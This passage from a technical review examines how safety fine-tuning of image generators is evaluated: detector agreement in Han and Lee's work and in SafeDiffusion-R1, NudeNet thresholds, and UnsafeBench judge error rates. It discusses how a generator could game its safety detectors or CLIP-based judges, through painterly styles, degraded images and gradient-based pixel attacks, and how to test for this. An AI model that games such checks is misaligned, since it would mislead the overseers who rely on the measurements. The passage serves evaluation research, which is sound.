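The table gives some reason to worry about that. On v1.5 and v2.0, the Q16 rate is exactly 0.02 above the training detectors' rate in all 24 cells for the untouched generator and the five competing methods. Only Han and Lee's own method departs from this pattern on those versions. On v3.0, the difference varies.

One would expect the difference between two classifiers with different architectures and definitions of harm to vary more. If they disagreed on only 5% of the images (about 32 of 647), chance alone would typically change the difference by about 0.9 points from one cell to another. Han and Lee attribute the small differences to Q16's decision boundary and coverage, but that doesn't explain why the difference would be identical across such dissimilar methods.

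The two sides may flag almost exactly the same images, in which case ρ is close to 1 and Q16 adds little. Han and Lee may also have made a mistake in preparing the table. The published rates aren't enough to tell whether either explanation is correct. It would help a great deal to know how many images were flagged by both sides, by only one and by neither, which Han and Lee could count from their existing scores.

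### Significance tests on the training side

Han and Lee also report that their lead over SAFREE was statistically significant (p < 0.05) on all three generators. The tests used the continuous harm score from the training side, so they don't support the independent Q16 result, even though the paper mentions them directly after it. Significance tests are used to judge whether a difference could be due to chance, and a policy that reliably fooled its training detectors would pass.

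Under Q16, SAFREE scores 0.23 and the policy 0.20 on ordinary v1.5 prompts, a difference of about 19 images. That difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if Q16 labelled the two methods' images differently on fewer than roughly 95 of the 647 prompts. Han and Lee don't report that number, so the policy's small lead over SAFREE may be due to chance, but its drop from the untouched generator's 0.43 is far too large for that.

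### Testing the probe on steered images

Han and Lee also checked whether the probe stayed accurate once the policy changed the images. They tested it first on runs of the untouched generator and then on runs that the trained policy steered.

| Probe's accuracy against the two detectors | Untouched generator | With the policy steering |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of harmful cases missed | 0.04 | 0.06 |
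| Average error in the harm score | 0.03 | 0.04 |

AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random harmful case than to a random harmless one. The probe became slightly worse on all three measures, and the share of harmful cases it missed rose by half, but it still caught 94% of them. Misses alone could produce a drop like the one from 0.41 to 0.21 only if the probe's sensitivity had fallen by about half. The policy therefore doesn't seem to have succeeded mainly by evading the probe.

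"Harmful" here means that the combined score from NudeNet and the moderation model was high. If the policy had found images that both detectors misclassify, the probe could agree perfectly with the detectors and still be wrong. Han and Lee acknowledge that the probe inherits the detectors' biases and gaps in coverage. Repeating the before-and-after comparison with human labels would test the detectors.

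## SafeDiffusion-R1: two detectors rank two versions of a model in opposite order

Han and Lee's held-out judge agreed very closely with their training detectors, but in *SafeDiffusion-R1* (May 2026), two detectors disagree about which of two models is safer. Kumar, Deria and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and ran both on the I2P prompts. NudeNet found 31 exposed body parts in the main version's images and 15 in those of the "unsafe anchor" version. Q16 labelled 18.07% of the main version's images inappropriate, compared with 33.43% of the unsafe-anchor version's.

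Most of the difference under NudeNet disappears when we account for which body parts it counted. The difference under Q16 remains, but is hard to interpret because Q16 and the reward both rely on CLIP-type models.

### A reward made from phrases

Kumar and colleagues compute the reward with HPSv2, not a safety classifier. HPSv2 is a CLIP-based model that predicts which images people prefer. It encodes the image and the text as vectors of length one, z_I and z_T, and their dot product measures how well the image matches the text.

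The researchers describe safety with short phrases, which they call anchors. The safe anchors include "a wholesome, PG-rated photo" and "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons", and the unsafe ones include "pornographic material". Subtracting the average unsafe vector from the average safe vector, and scaling the result to length one, gives a safety direction v. The program then shifts the prompt's vector towards safety before comparing it with the image:

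reward = z_I · (z_T + 0.5 × v) / length of (z_T + 0.5 × v)

The generator still receives the original prompt, and only the reward uses the shifted one. In the paper's main text, the shift applies only to prompts that point away from v, but in the pseudo-code it applies to every prompt.

The update is GRPO. The generator makes 16 images for a prompt, and the program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

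advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then reinforces above-average images, as in DDPO, with tight limits on how much each update can change the model. Dividing by the standard deviation matters because rewards differ a lot between prompts. Images for harmless prompts receive rewards of about 0.25 to 0.30, while explicit images for unsafe prompts receive less than 0.08.

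All 16 images share one prompt, so the length in the reward formula is the same for each of them and cancels out of the advantage. Their ranking depends only on

match with the original prompt + 0.5 × match with v

A nude image therefore still earns credit for matching a prompt that asks for nudity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it scores 0.30 on the prompt and −0.10 on v, while a clothed image scores 0.26 and 0.05. The clothed image wins by 0.285 to 0.25. If the weight on v were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the nude image would win by 0.28 to 0.27.

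Kumar and colleagues chose the weight of 0.5 by comparing nudity rates on validation prompts. If they measured those rates with NudeNet, as seems likely, NudeNet isn't strictly a held-out judge. But using a detector to choose one setting creates far less opportunity for gaming that detector than training the generator on its score for thousands of updates would.

### Which results belong to which version

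The main version has both safe and unsafe anchors. The unsafe-anchor version keeps the unsafe phrases but replaces the safe ones with an almost empty prompt, a single full stop, so its direction v points away from pornography but not towards anything in particular.

The abstract of *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports the 18.07% and the 15 detections together, as results of one method. In the tables, the 18.07% belongs to the main version and the 15 detections to the unsafe-anchor version, and no version achieves both. The project page separates the two NudeNet counts correctly, but a copy of the model card attributes both headline results to a single checkpoint.

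The documents also differ on the main version's anchors. The paper lists five safe phrases and three unsafe ones, while the model card lists 25 safe and 20 unsafe. The comparison below follows the paper.

### What NudeNet counted

The table shows how often NudeNet found each exposed part at a confidence threshold of 0.6.

| Exposed part | Untouched v1.4 | Main version | Unsafe-anchor version |
|---|---|---|---|
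| Female breasts | 183 | 1 | 3 |
| Female genitalia | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Male chest | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| Male genitalia | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Buttocks | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Feet | 42 | 8 | 4 |
| Belly | 171 | 9 | 3 |
| Armpits | 129 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 646 | 31 | 15 |

Feet, bellies and armpits make up 27 of the main version's 31 detections and 12 of the unsafe-anchor version's 15. The remaining 4 and 3 detections are explicit, and a difference of one across 4,703 prompts is too small to rank the two models. The unsafe-anchor version may draw more clothes or fewer people, but the table doesn't show that it produces less nudity in the ordinary sense.

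NudeNet's own errors could account for what remains. *Selective Amnesia* (2023), which introduced an earlier method for removing concepts, examined the I2P images from its model that NudeNet had flagged. Six images flagged for exposed female genitalia showed none. NudeNet also tended to get people's sex wrong, which inflated the count of female breasts.

### How class lists and thresholds change the totals

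Other papers count fewer parts. For three of its test sets, *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) leaves out feet, bellies and armpits. ShieldDiff's list leaves out the male chest as well, and Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. Applying these lists to the published counts gives quite different results. The table below includes AdvUnlearn and SAeUron, two earlier methods with low totals. (The published counts have no column for the anus, which some of the lists include.)

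| Parts counted | Untouched v1.4 | Main version | Unsafe-anchor version | AdvUnlearn | SAeUron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 646 | 31 | 15 | 23 | 18 |
| Without feet, belly, armpits | 304 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Also without male chest | 258 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Genitalia only | 31 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The unsafe-anchor version ranks first on the full list of body parts, but AdvUnlearn ranks first when feet, bellies and armpits are excluded. Thirteen of AdvUnlearn's 23 detections were feet. All four methods removed nearly all the explicit nudity that NudeNet can find, so their ranking depends mostly on which body parts a researcher counts.

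A broad list of body parts can also distort a rate that covers other harms. *SHIFT* combines Q16 with NudeNet and counts an image as inappropriate if it shows any of nine exposed body parts. The list includes feet, so a picture of someone barefoot on a beach would count.

Changing the threshold can reorder methods too. *Nudity Erasure on COCO 30K (val)*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists NudeNet rates for several methods at four thresholds. At 0.5, ESD had a clear lead, with a rate of 2.36% against 3.42% for UCE, another erasure method. At 0.7, the two were nearly tied, with UCE slightly ahead at 0.68% against 0.74%, a difference of about 18 images in 30,000.

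The threshold also affects how large an improvement looks. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 lowered the best method's rate from 3.64% to 0.06% and the worst method's from 13.84% to 1.68%. The worst method's rate was therefore about four times the best method's at 0.3 and 28 times at 0.8.

Even papers that name the same detector may use different versions of it. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* runs an older NudeNet model called "detector_v2", while *SHIFT* runs version 3.4.2. *Rethinking Negative Prompting* uses both generations because it follows the version, threshold and list that earlier papers used for each test set. Comparisons within each of its tables are therefore fair, but totals from different tables are hard to compare.

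### A low unsafe score from damaged images

Kumar and colleagues also tried other rewards and measured the average NudeNet unsafe score of images generated from nudity prompts. The "SafeCLIP" reward in the table is higher for images that match harmless prompts and lower for images that match unsafe ones. One variant adds a penalty of 5 whenever LLaVA, a vision-language model, classifies an image as matching an unsafe description.

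| Reward | Average unsafe score | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched v1.4) | 0.99 | 90.91 | 27.07 |
| SafeCLIP, 7,000 harmless prompts | 0.246 | 99.59 | 28.76 |
| The same, with the LLaVA penalty | 0.151 | 103.40 | 28.44 |
| Negative CLIP score only | 0.018 | 167.49 | 23.31 |
| Shifted-prompt reward | 0.002 | 98.52 | 28.74 |

The negative-CLIP reward multiplies the match with an unsafe prompt by −1 and has no term for harmless prompts. An image that matches nothing scores well, and the generator learned to make blurred images with collapsed colours and little structure. As with SalUn, the nudity score alone looks excellent, but FID and the CLIP score show the damage.

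A detector can also miss nudity when the image quality is poor. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) found that NudeNet missed between 4.4% and 14.4% of unsafe images in its tests, often when image quality was low or the body parts were small. A low score on damaged images is therefore weak evidence that the nudity is gone.

The shifted-prompt reward reached a lower unsafe score with much less damage. Its FID still rose from 91 to 99, and on a separate test with ordinary COCO captions it rose from 37.35 to 52.28. Kumar and colleagues attribute the COCO increase mainly to training on synthetic images. (The two tests give very different FIDs for the same untouched model, so their figures aren't comparable with each other.)

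Unlike the negative-CLIP model, the unsafe-anchor version is still rewarded for matching the original prompt. Its FID on COCO was 48.50, slightly better than the main version's, so broken images don't seem to explain its low NudeNet count. But this FID was measured on ordinary captions, and images from unsafe prompts could still be damaged.

### What Q16 flagged

Q16 shows a much larger difference between the two versions, and it favours the main version for every kind of prompt.

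| I2P prompt category | Untouched v1.4 | Main version | Unsafe-anchor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2% | 16.02% | 30.74% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 25.12% | 39.56% |
| Violence | 46.3% | 17.33% | 32.01% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 15.86% | 36.83% |
| Sexual | 60.2% | 11.60% | 27.18% |
| Shocking | 59.5% | 14.60% | 26.17% |
| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 26.00% | 40.44% |
| Overall | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |

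The categories describe the prompts, so the sexual row is the share of images from sexual prompts that Q16 flagged as inappropriate for any reason. If each of the 931 sexual prompts produced one image, Q16 flagged about 108 images from the main version and 253 from the unsafe-anchor version.

Most of those 253 images can't contain explicit nudity unless NudeNet missed about 99% of it, because it made only three explicit detections in the unsafe-anchor version's images from all 4,703 prompts. For comparison, *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* reports that its nudity detector had a miss rate of 11.94% on images from Stable Diffusion and 24.78% on one set of web images.

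Q16 also detects nudity poorly. Schramowski and colleagues attribute this to the photographs used to build Q16, which include little or no explicit nudity, and they added NudeNet for this reason. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses Q16 only for the six I2P categories other than nudity.

The untouched generator's rate of 48.9% is harder to trust, because it exceeds the 39% that Schramowski and colleagues got with Q16 and NudeNet combined. Q16 alone can't flag more than both detectors together on the same images with the same settings. The discrepancy may be because some of the comparison figures come from papers that combined the two detectors and used a broader definition of nudity, as *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced ESD, did. Both versions of SafeDiffusion-R1 presumably went through the same procedure,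 so comparing them with each other is safer than comparing either with the other rows.

### Why the two judges might disagree

NudeNet and Q16 use different definitions of harm, so both rankings could be right. The two versions may be about equally good at removing nudity, while the main version is better at removing other harmful content.

The anchors give a reason to expect that. The unsafe-anchor version's reward discourages only sexual content, whereas the main version's safe phrases also rule out violence, gore and weapons. Kumar and colleagues present the main version's lower rates for violence and self-harm as generalization, because its unsafe training prompts were all about nudity. They are right about the prompts, but the reward also covered some of the other harms. The unsafe-anchor version may have failed to reduce those harms because its reward didn't cover them.

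Harm could also have moved from nudity to something else, but the table gives little evidence of a large shift. The unsafe-anchor version has a higher rate than the untouched generator in only two categories, harassment (by 2.1 points) and illegal activity (by 0.4 points). The table could still hide a shift within a category. If a sexual prompt used to produce a nude and now produces a bloodied figure, Q16 may flag both images, leaving the rate for the sexual category unchanged.

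False alarms are a more serious possibility. Suppose that Q16 catches 80% of harmful images and wrongly flags 9% of harmless ones, the rate that Schramowski and colleagues estimated for Q16 and NudeNet combined. Correcting for these errors gives a true harm rate of about 13% for the main version and 34% for the unsafe-anchor version. False alarms can't create this difference if their rate is the same for both versions. For both to be equally harmful at 13%, Q16 would have to flag about 27% of the unsafe-anchor version's harmless images, three times the assumed rate. Those images would have to look systematically different from the main version's, with darker scenes or grimmer faces, for example.

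The judges may also have different thresholds for how severe an image must be to count as unsafe. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* raises this possibility when a detector disagrees with a vision-language judge, and sets Q16's threshold at 0.7. If many of the unsafe-anchor version's images scored just above Q16's threshold, a higher threshold would shrink the difference.

Different definitions don't explain every reversal. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) compared sets of prompts meant to make image generators produce unsafe images. The set with the highest average rate under NudeNet (51.36%) had the lowest under both Q16 (12.48%) and Stable Diffusion's own safety filter (1.52%). Since that filter also targets sexual content, NudeNet and the filter are unlikely to both be right, unless NudeNet was counting body parts that the filter is meant to allow.

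### A CLIP-based judge for a CLIP-based reward

Q16's preference for the main version could also come from a resemblance between Q16 and the reward. If its two learned vectors and the image vector all have length one, Q16 flags an image when

image vector · (acceptable vector − inappropriate vector) < 0

The reward in SafeDiffusion-R1 favours images with a high z_I · v, where v is the safe average minus the unsafe average, scaled to length one. Both calculations measure how far an image lies along a line from "bad" to "good" in a CLIP-type space. As with the CLIP-based terms in Han and Lee's reward, a generator trained to move its images along one line may also move them along the other, whether or not the harm goes away. For example, it might make the light brighter or the faces more cheerful.

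This would be gaming, and it would help the main version more, because its safe anchors use words such as "wholesome" and "appropriate", which seem close to what Q16's acceptable vector represents. The unsafe-anchor version has no such phrases. We would therefore expect the pattern in the Q16 table if the main version really were safer, but also if it had partly learned to score well with CLIP-type judges.

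The two lines can't be identical. HPSv2 uses a larger network (ViT-H/14) than the version of Q16 that *SHIFT* describes (ViT-L/14), and its developers trained it on human preferences rather than moral ratings. Evidence also suggests that Q16 measures more than the quirks of CLIP. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) scored many generators and settings for violence with both Q16 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, and found a correlation of 0.943 between the two sets of scores.

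That correlation is reassuring about Q16 in general, but it compares average scores for whole models and settings, and two judges can rank models in the same order while flagging different images. The correlation also doesn't show that the judges would still agree after a model is trained against a CLIP-type reward, as it was here.

The same paper suggests a better way to check for nudity. It used NudeNet to guide its generator. Because grading with NudeNet might therefore bias the results, it added a nudity classifier from another developer, Falcons.ai. The two classifiers disagreed in places, but the method still outperformed the alternatives under both. Because they share a definition of harm, their agreement is easier to interpret than a comparison between NudeNet and Q16.

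SafeDiffusion-R1's evidence on nudity is fairly strong, because NudeNet doesn't use CLIP and its explicit detections fell from 304 to 4 in the main version and to 3 in the other. The evidence on the remaining harms is less certain, because Q16 is their only judge in the main comparison.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Kumar and colleagues could test the explanations without training another model. They could run Q16 on images of harmless subjects from both versions and from the untouched generator, since nearly every flag would then be a false alarm. They could also have people rate images from the I2P prompts, including images that Q16 passed, without knowing which version made them, or use a judge that covers the same harms without using CLIP.

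| Explanation | Q16 on harmless prompts | People rating the I2P images | Broad judge without CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-anchor version leaves more non-nude harm | Similar rates for both versions | Most of its Q16 flags are correct | Similar difference between versions |
| Q16 raises more false alarms on it | Higher rate for the unsafe-anchor version | Many of its Q16 flags are wrong | Smaller difference, because its rate is lower |
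| Main version games CLIP-type judges | Main version may fall below the untouched generator | Q16 passes many of its harmful images | Smaller difference, because the main version's rate is higher |

To find out whether harm has shifted from one category to another, raters would also need to see the original generator's image for the same prompt and record the kind of harm in each image. Those labels would show if sexual content fell while violence rose, even if the overall harm rate stayed the same.

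## UnsafeBench: how often classifiers and vision-language judges err on generated images

Correcting SafeDiffusion-R1's Q16 rates required a guess about how often Q16 makes mistakes. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) measured error rates for eight judges on about 10,000 human-labelled images, half of which came from a generator. The final version (2025) keeps the same images and scores. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, did best overall, but on hate-related images it wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless ones.

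### The images and the judges

For UnsafeBench, researchers turned 11 categories of harm from an OpenAI content policy into 158 search terms, such as "swastika" and "Confederate flag" for hate. They used these to search LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and Lexica, the gallery that also supplied the I2P prompts, and collected 12,932 images. Two researchers labelled each image as safe, unsafe or impossible to classify, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. Removing the 2,786 unclassifiable images left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones.

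Many of the safe images are close to unsafe, because they came from a search for harmful content. A judge will probably flag them wrongly more often than it would holiday photographs. They are therefore a fairly good stand-in for the output of a safety-tuned generator, which still receives prompts about harmful subjects.

The labels are also imperfect. The UnsafeBench preprint gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 for agreement among annotators (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the published version gives 0.697 for the same label counts.

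Five of the judges are conventional classifiers: Q16, NudeNet, Stable Diffusion's built-in safety filter, NSFW_Detector, and MultiHeaded, which has separate outputs for five kinds of harm. All except NudeNet use CLIP. UnsafeBench tests an older NudeNet model that labels the whole image, so its scores don't directly apply to the body-part detector that graded ShieldDiff and SafeDiffusion-R1. The other three judges are vision-language models: GPT-4V and two smaller open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP.

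### What the F1 scores hide

Qu and colleagues report F1, which combines misses and false alarms in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × harmful images caught / (2 × harmful images caught + harmful images missed + false alarms)

The "flag everything" column is a calculation from the label counts. It shows the score of a useless rule that calls every image unsafe.

| Category | Unsafe images / all images | Flag everything | Q16 | MultiHeaded | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | GPT-4V |
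|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 160 / 990 | 0.278 | 0.533 | 0.292 | 0.210 | 0.270 | 0.423 |
| Harassment | 209 / 933 | 0.366 | 0.475 | – | 0.189 | 0.368 | 0.681 |
| Violence | 406 / 960 | 0.594 | 0.648 | 0.426 | 0.550 | 0.615 | 0.738 |
| Self-harm | 185 / 994 | 0.314 | 0.483 | – | 0.590 | 0.333 | 0.590 |
| Sexual | 683 / 1,054 | 0.786 | – | 0.757 | 0.780 | 0.777 | 0.847 |
| Shocking | 594 / 1,151 | 0.681 | 0.784 | 0.749 | 0.800 | 0.697 | 0.839 |
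| Illegal activity | 448 / 859 | 0.686 | 0.571 | – | 0.519 | 0.687 | 0.780 |
| Deception | 281 / 809 | 0.516 | 0.652 | – | 0.332 | 0.506 | 0.673 |
| Political | 487 / 831 | 0.739 | 0.482 | 0.600 | 0.266 | 0.660 | 0.780 |
| Health | 279 / 769 | 0.532 | 0.498 | – | 0.575 | 0.545 | 0.492 |
| Spam | 316 / 796 | 0.568 | – | – | 0.054 | 0.490 | 0.537 |

UnsafeBench describes sexual content as one of the two categories that judges detect best. But about two thirds of the images in that category are unsafe, so a judge that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.786. Only GPT-4V beats that, while Stable Diffusion's filter scores 0.785, NSFW_Detector 0.738 and NudeNet 0.624. Judges with lower scores can still be more useful than one that flags everything, because that one can't tell two generators apart. But an F1 near 0.8 is weak evidence of accuracy when most of the images are unsafe.

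NudeNet's low score may partly reflect a narrower definition of sexual content. The benchmark counts suggestive poses and sex toys as sexual, but a nudity classifier could reasonably not flag either.

For hate, Qu and colleagues also give the two error rates separately, which are much more useful for checking a generator.

| Judge, hate-related images | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
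| Q16 | 69.4% | 83.4% | 0.533 |
| GPT-4V | 85.6% | 57.5% | 0.423 |

GPT-4V misses half as many hateful images as Q16 but raises two and a half times as many false alarms. It ranks lower on F1 because harmless images outnumber hateful ones by five to one in this category. If hateful and harmless images were equally common and each judge kept its error rates, both would score about 0.75. GPT-4V's sensitivity makes it more useful for finding hidden harm, but its false alarms are a problem for estimating a harm rate.

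### From photographs to generated images

Researchers developed most of these classifiers on real photographs and now use them to grade image generators. The table below compares F1 scores on sexual images from the web and from Lexica.

| Judge | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.817 | 0.757 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
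| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

Averaged across the categories each judge covers, F1 was lower on generated images than on real ones for three judges, higher for four and the same (0.71) for GPT-4V. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector, which were trained on real photographs, did worse on generated images, while MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, did better on them. Much seems to depend on a judge's training data.

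Some of these changes come from the mix of images rather than the judges. In the sexual category, the share of unsafe images drops from 69% on the web to 61% on Lexica, which lowers the "flag everything" score by 0.06. The effect is larger for hate, where Q16's F1 drops from 0.641 to 0.336. If Q16 had made errors at the same rates on both sources, the different mix of images alone would have lowered its F1 from about 0.60 to 0.43.

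Qu and colleagues noticed that the generated images judges got wrong often had an artistic style or were grids of several small pictures. To test both features, they took real unsafe photographs that the classifiers had labelled correctly, used Stable Diffusion to make increasingly strong oil-painting versions, and separately arranged the photographs into grids of up to 4 × 4. After they removed cases where the content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally classified fewer of these images correctly as the style grew stronger and the grids larger.

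The sample is tiny, and the classifiers' accuracy could only fall because it started at 100% by selection. But selection alone is unlikely to explain the steady decline. The decline also suggests an easy way for fine-tuning to game a classifier. A generator that drifts towards painterly nudes could be flagged less often, even though a person would see the same nudity.

### Searching for a classifier's mistakes

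UnsafeBench also tested whether very slight changes to every pixel would make each judge misclassify images it had previously classified correctly. When the changes were random, the five conventional classifiers still got at least 99.9% right. When an attack called PGD used the classifier's gradient to choose changes within the same size limit, they got at most 0.3% right. This result is relevant to methods that train a generator with the classifier's own gradient.

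The two open vision-language models did better, getting 47% to 71% correct under the same attack. GPT-4V's gradient isn't public, so the researchers couldn't attack it this way.

This supports the idea that a classifier's mistakes are much easier to find with a gradient. It doesn't show that fine-tuning a generator would find them, because the attack changed finished images directly, whereas fine-tuning changes only the generator's weights, which have to produce such pixels for many prompts at once.

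### How a vision-language judge receives its policy

The user gives a vision-language judge an image, a text description of what counts as unsafe, and an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The definition of harm can therefore change with every image, whereas a conventional classifier's definition is fixed during training.

Small changes to the prompt substantially improved GPT-4V's overall F1 on the same images and labels. Qu and colleagues first asked GPT-4V only to classify the image, leaving the definition of "unsafe" to the model, and F1 was 0.61. Adding the written definition of the category raised F1 to 0.68. Also telling the model to forget its own definition and use the new one raised it to 0.71.

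Rewording the judge's prompt can therefore change a generator's measured harm rate. Qu and colleagues took a majority vote over the three prompts. This makes the result depend less on any one wording but triples the number of queries. Classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and cost about $20.

The answer then has to become a yes or no. Qu and colleagues let the models answer freely and trained a small language model to sort the answers, with 99.2% accuracy on a sample of 600. *SafetyPairs* (2025) instead reads the probabilities that the model gives to its possible next words, ignores all but the permitted answers, and rescales the rest. With "safe" and "unsafe" as the two answers, this amounts to

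unsafe score = Pr("unsafe") / (Pr("safe") + Pr("unsafe"))

The user sets a threshold on the score. Flagging images above 0.3 instead of 0.5 will catch more harmful images and raise more false alarms. A ROC curve plots this trade-off at every threshold, so it can show whether a judge that misses a lot of harm has a badly placed threshold or can't tell harmful images from safe ones at any setting. A test for gaming should use the same threshold before and after fine-tuning, chosen without looking at the fine-tuned model's results.

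Refusals are another source of error, since a commercial model may decline to assess an explicit image. Qu and colleagues count a refusal as "unsafe" because the image has triggered the model's safeguards. That makes sense for explicit nudity, but a model might also refuse a harmless medical picture. Suppose a judge flags 40 of 1,000 images and refuses to assess another 30. The flagged rate is 7% if refusals count as unsafe, 4% if they count as safe and 4.1% if they are excluded. The last two figures would be far too low if most of the refused images were explicit, so a paper should report the number of refusals as well as the rate.

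### Dedicated safety models and newer judges

GPT-4V is long out of date, and developers have since released vision-language models made specifically for moderation. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Meta made the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout and fine-tuning it to follow a standard list of hazards. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) introduced Google's competing model. *LlavaGuard* (2024) describes a family of open models that return a label, a category and a written reason.

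These models are less flexible than their text prompts suggest. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 fixed categories for Llama Guard, nine for LlavaGuard and six for ShieldGemma. A user can switch off a LlavaGuard category or adjust its rules, but can't add a new one.

Piao and colleagues also ran several of the models on nine of UnsafeBench's 11 categories. ShieldGemma 2 had an overall F1 of 0.473, QwenGuard (a related open model) 0.436 and a version of Llama Guard 0.227. InstructBLIP, a general model from 2023, had scored 0.559 in the original benchmark. The model that Piao and colleagues trained scored 0.722.

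If the test had the benchmark's usual mix of images, Llama Guard's F1 of 0.227 means that it caught roughly 13% to 30% of the unsafe ones, however many false alarms it raised. It scored zero on hate. This may be partly because its list of hazards differs from the benchmark's, but a researcher who used it as a held-out judge for the benchmark's categories would see a low harm rate from almost any generator.

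*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow the policy they are given at all. It paired each of 265 images with about seven or eight policies, so that nearly every image was acceptable under some and forbidden under others. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity that a family policy forbids. The last column of the table is a paired score, which credits a model only when it handles such a change of policy correctly.

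| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Policy-shift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| QwenGuard | 47.2% | 39.2 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0% | 90.1 | not given |

The three dedicated models at the top were about as accurate as random guessing, which would be right half the time, so the policy gave them almost no help. The large general models did better but were still much less accurate than people.

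Song and colleagues made the test hard by choosing images near the boundary between policies. Its correct answers are partly machine-made. Three vision-language models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and fixed rules turned those facts into labels. PolicyShiftGuard is the researchers' own model, and part of its lead comes from policies like the ones it was trained on. On policies held back from training, Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate, at 78.3% against PolicyShiftGuard's 69.9%.

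Judges also err when a safe and an unsafe image differ only slightly. *SafetyPairs* tested judges on pairs of nearly identical images, one safe and one unsafe under a written policy. No judge, including GPT-4o, was right more than 76% of the time. Getting both images wrong was the rarest error, so a judge that failed on a pair usually gave both images the same verdict. A safety-tuned generator may make this kind of change, keeping the scene but removing one detail.

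The choice of policy can matter more than the choice of judge. Piao and colleagues had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five policies. The labelers marked none of the images unsafe under the most permissive policy and 59% unsafe under the strictest, which forbids pictures of people kissing. A harm rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper includes the full text of its policy.

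Even a large vision-language judge may also overlap with the reward model. *SafeVision* (2025) describes LlavaGuard-34B as a descendant of LLaVA, and LLaVA uses CLIP to process images, so LlavaGuard-34B isn't fully independent of a CLIP-based reward.

### Correcting a flagged rate

As in the earlier example of 1,000 images, we can use a judge's sensitivity and specificity to turn its flagged rate into an estimate of the true harm rate:

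true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of a tuned generator's images. The estimated true rate of unsafe images is 0.02 / 0.87, or 2.3%, so more than half of the flags are false alarms. If fine-tuning has shifted the generator towards unsafe images that the judge tends to miss, and sensitivity has fallen to 0.50, the estimate rises to 0.02 / 0.47, or 4.3%. That is nearly twice as high, but someone who sees only the flagged rate can't tell the two cases apart.

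We can also calculate how far the judge's sensitivity would have to fall for the whole improvement to be an illusion. Suppose the same judge flagged 30% of the images before fine-tuning, which corrects to a true rate of 31%, and flags only 5% afterward. For the true rate to still be 31%, the judge's sensitivity would have to drop to about 9%. If it dropped to 50%, the tuned model would look better than it is, but the true rate would still have fallen by 86%.

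Errors in specificity matter at least as much when few images are harmful. In the same example, a specificity of 0.99 instead of 0.97 raises the estimate from 2.3% to 4.5%, and a specificity of 0.95 lowers it to zero. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 harmless images, which should come from the tuned generator because ordinary photographs may give a very different figure.

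Correcting for the error rates that UnsafeBench reports for hate can change a published result. Q16 flagged 16.02% of the images that SafeDiffusion-R1's main version generated from hate prompts. In UnsafeBench's hate category, Q16 wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless images, well above the 9% that Schramowski and colleagues estimated for Q16 and NudeNet together. The corrected estimate of the share of unsafe images is therefore about zero for the main version. For the unsafe-anchor version, the correction lowers the share from 30.74% to about 27%.

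That makes the main version look even better by comparison, but only if Q16 errs at the same rates on both models' images as it did on UnsafeBench. There is little reason to expect this, because Q16's accuracy already depends on the kind of harm and possibly on the style of the image, and SafeDiffusion-R1's reward resembles Q16's own calculation. The correction removes errors that a judge makes on ordinary images, but removing errors created by fine-tuning would require measuring the judge's error rates again on the tuned model's output, including the images the judge passed.

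### Scorers that treat groups of people differently

A judge's error rate can also vary with who is in the image. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (April 2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues studied what happens when such a judge guides a generator. They examined reward models that predict image quality or human preference, including PickScore, ImageReward, CLIP and HPS. SafeDiffusion-R1's reward came from the same family of models.

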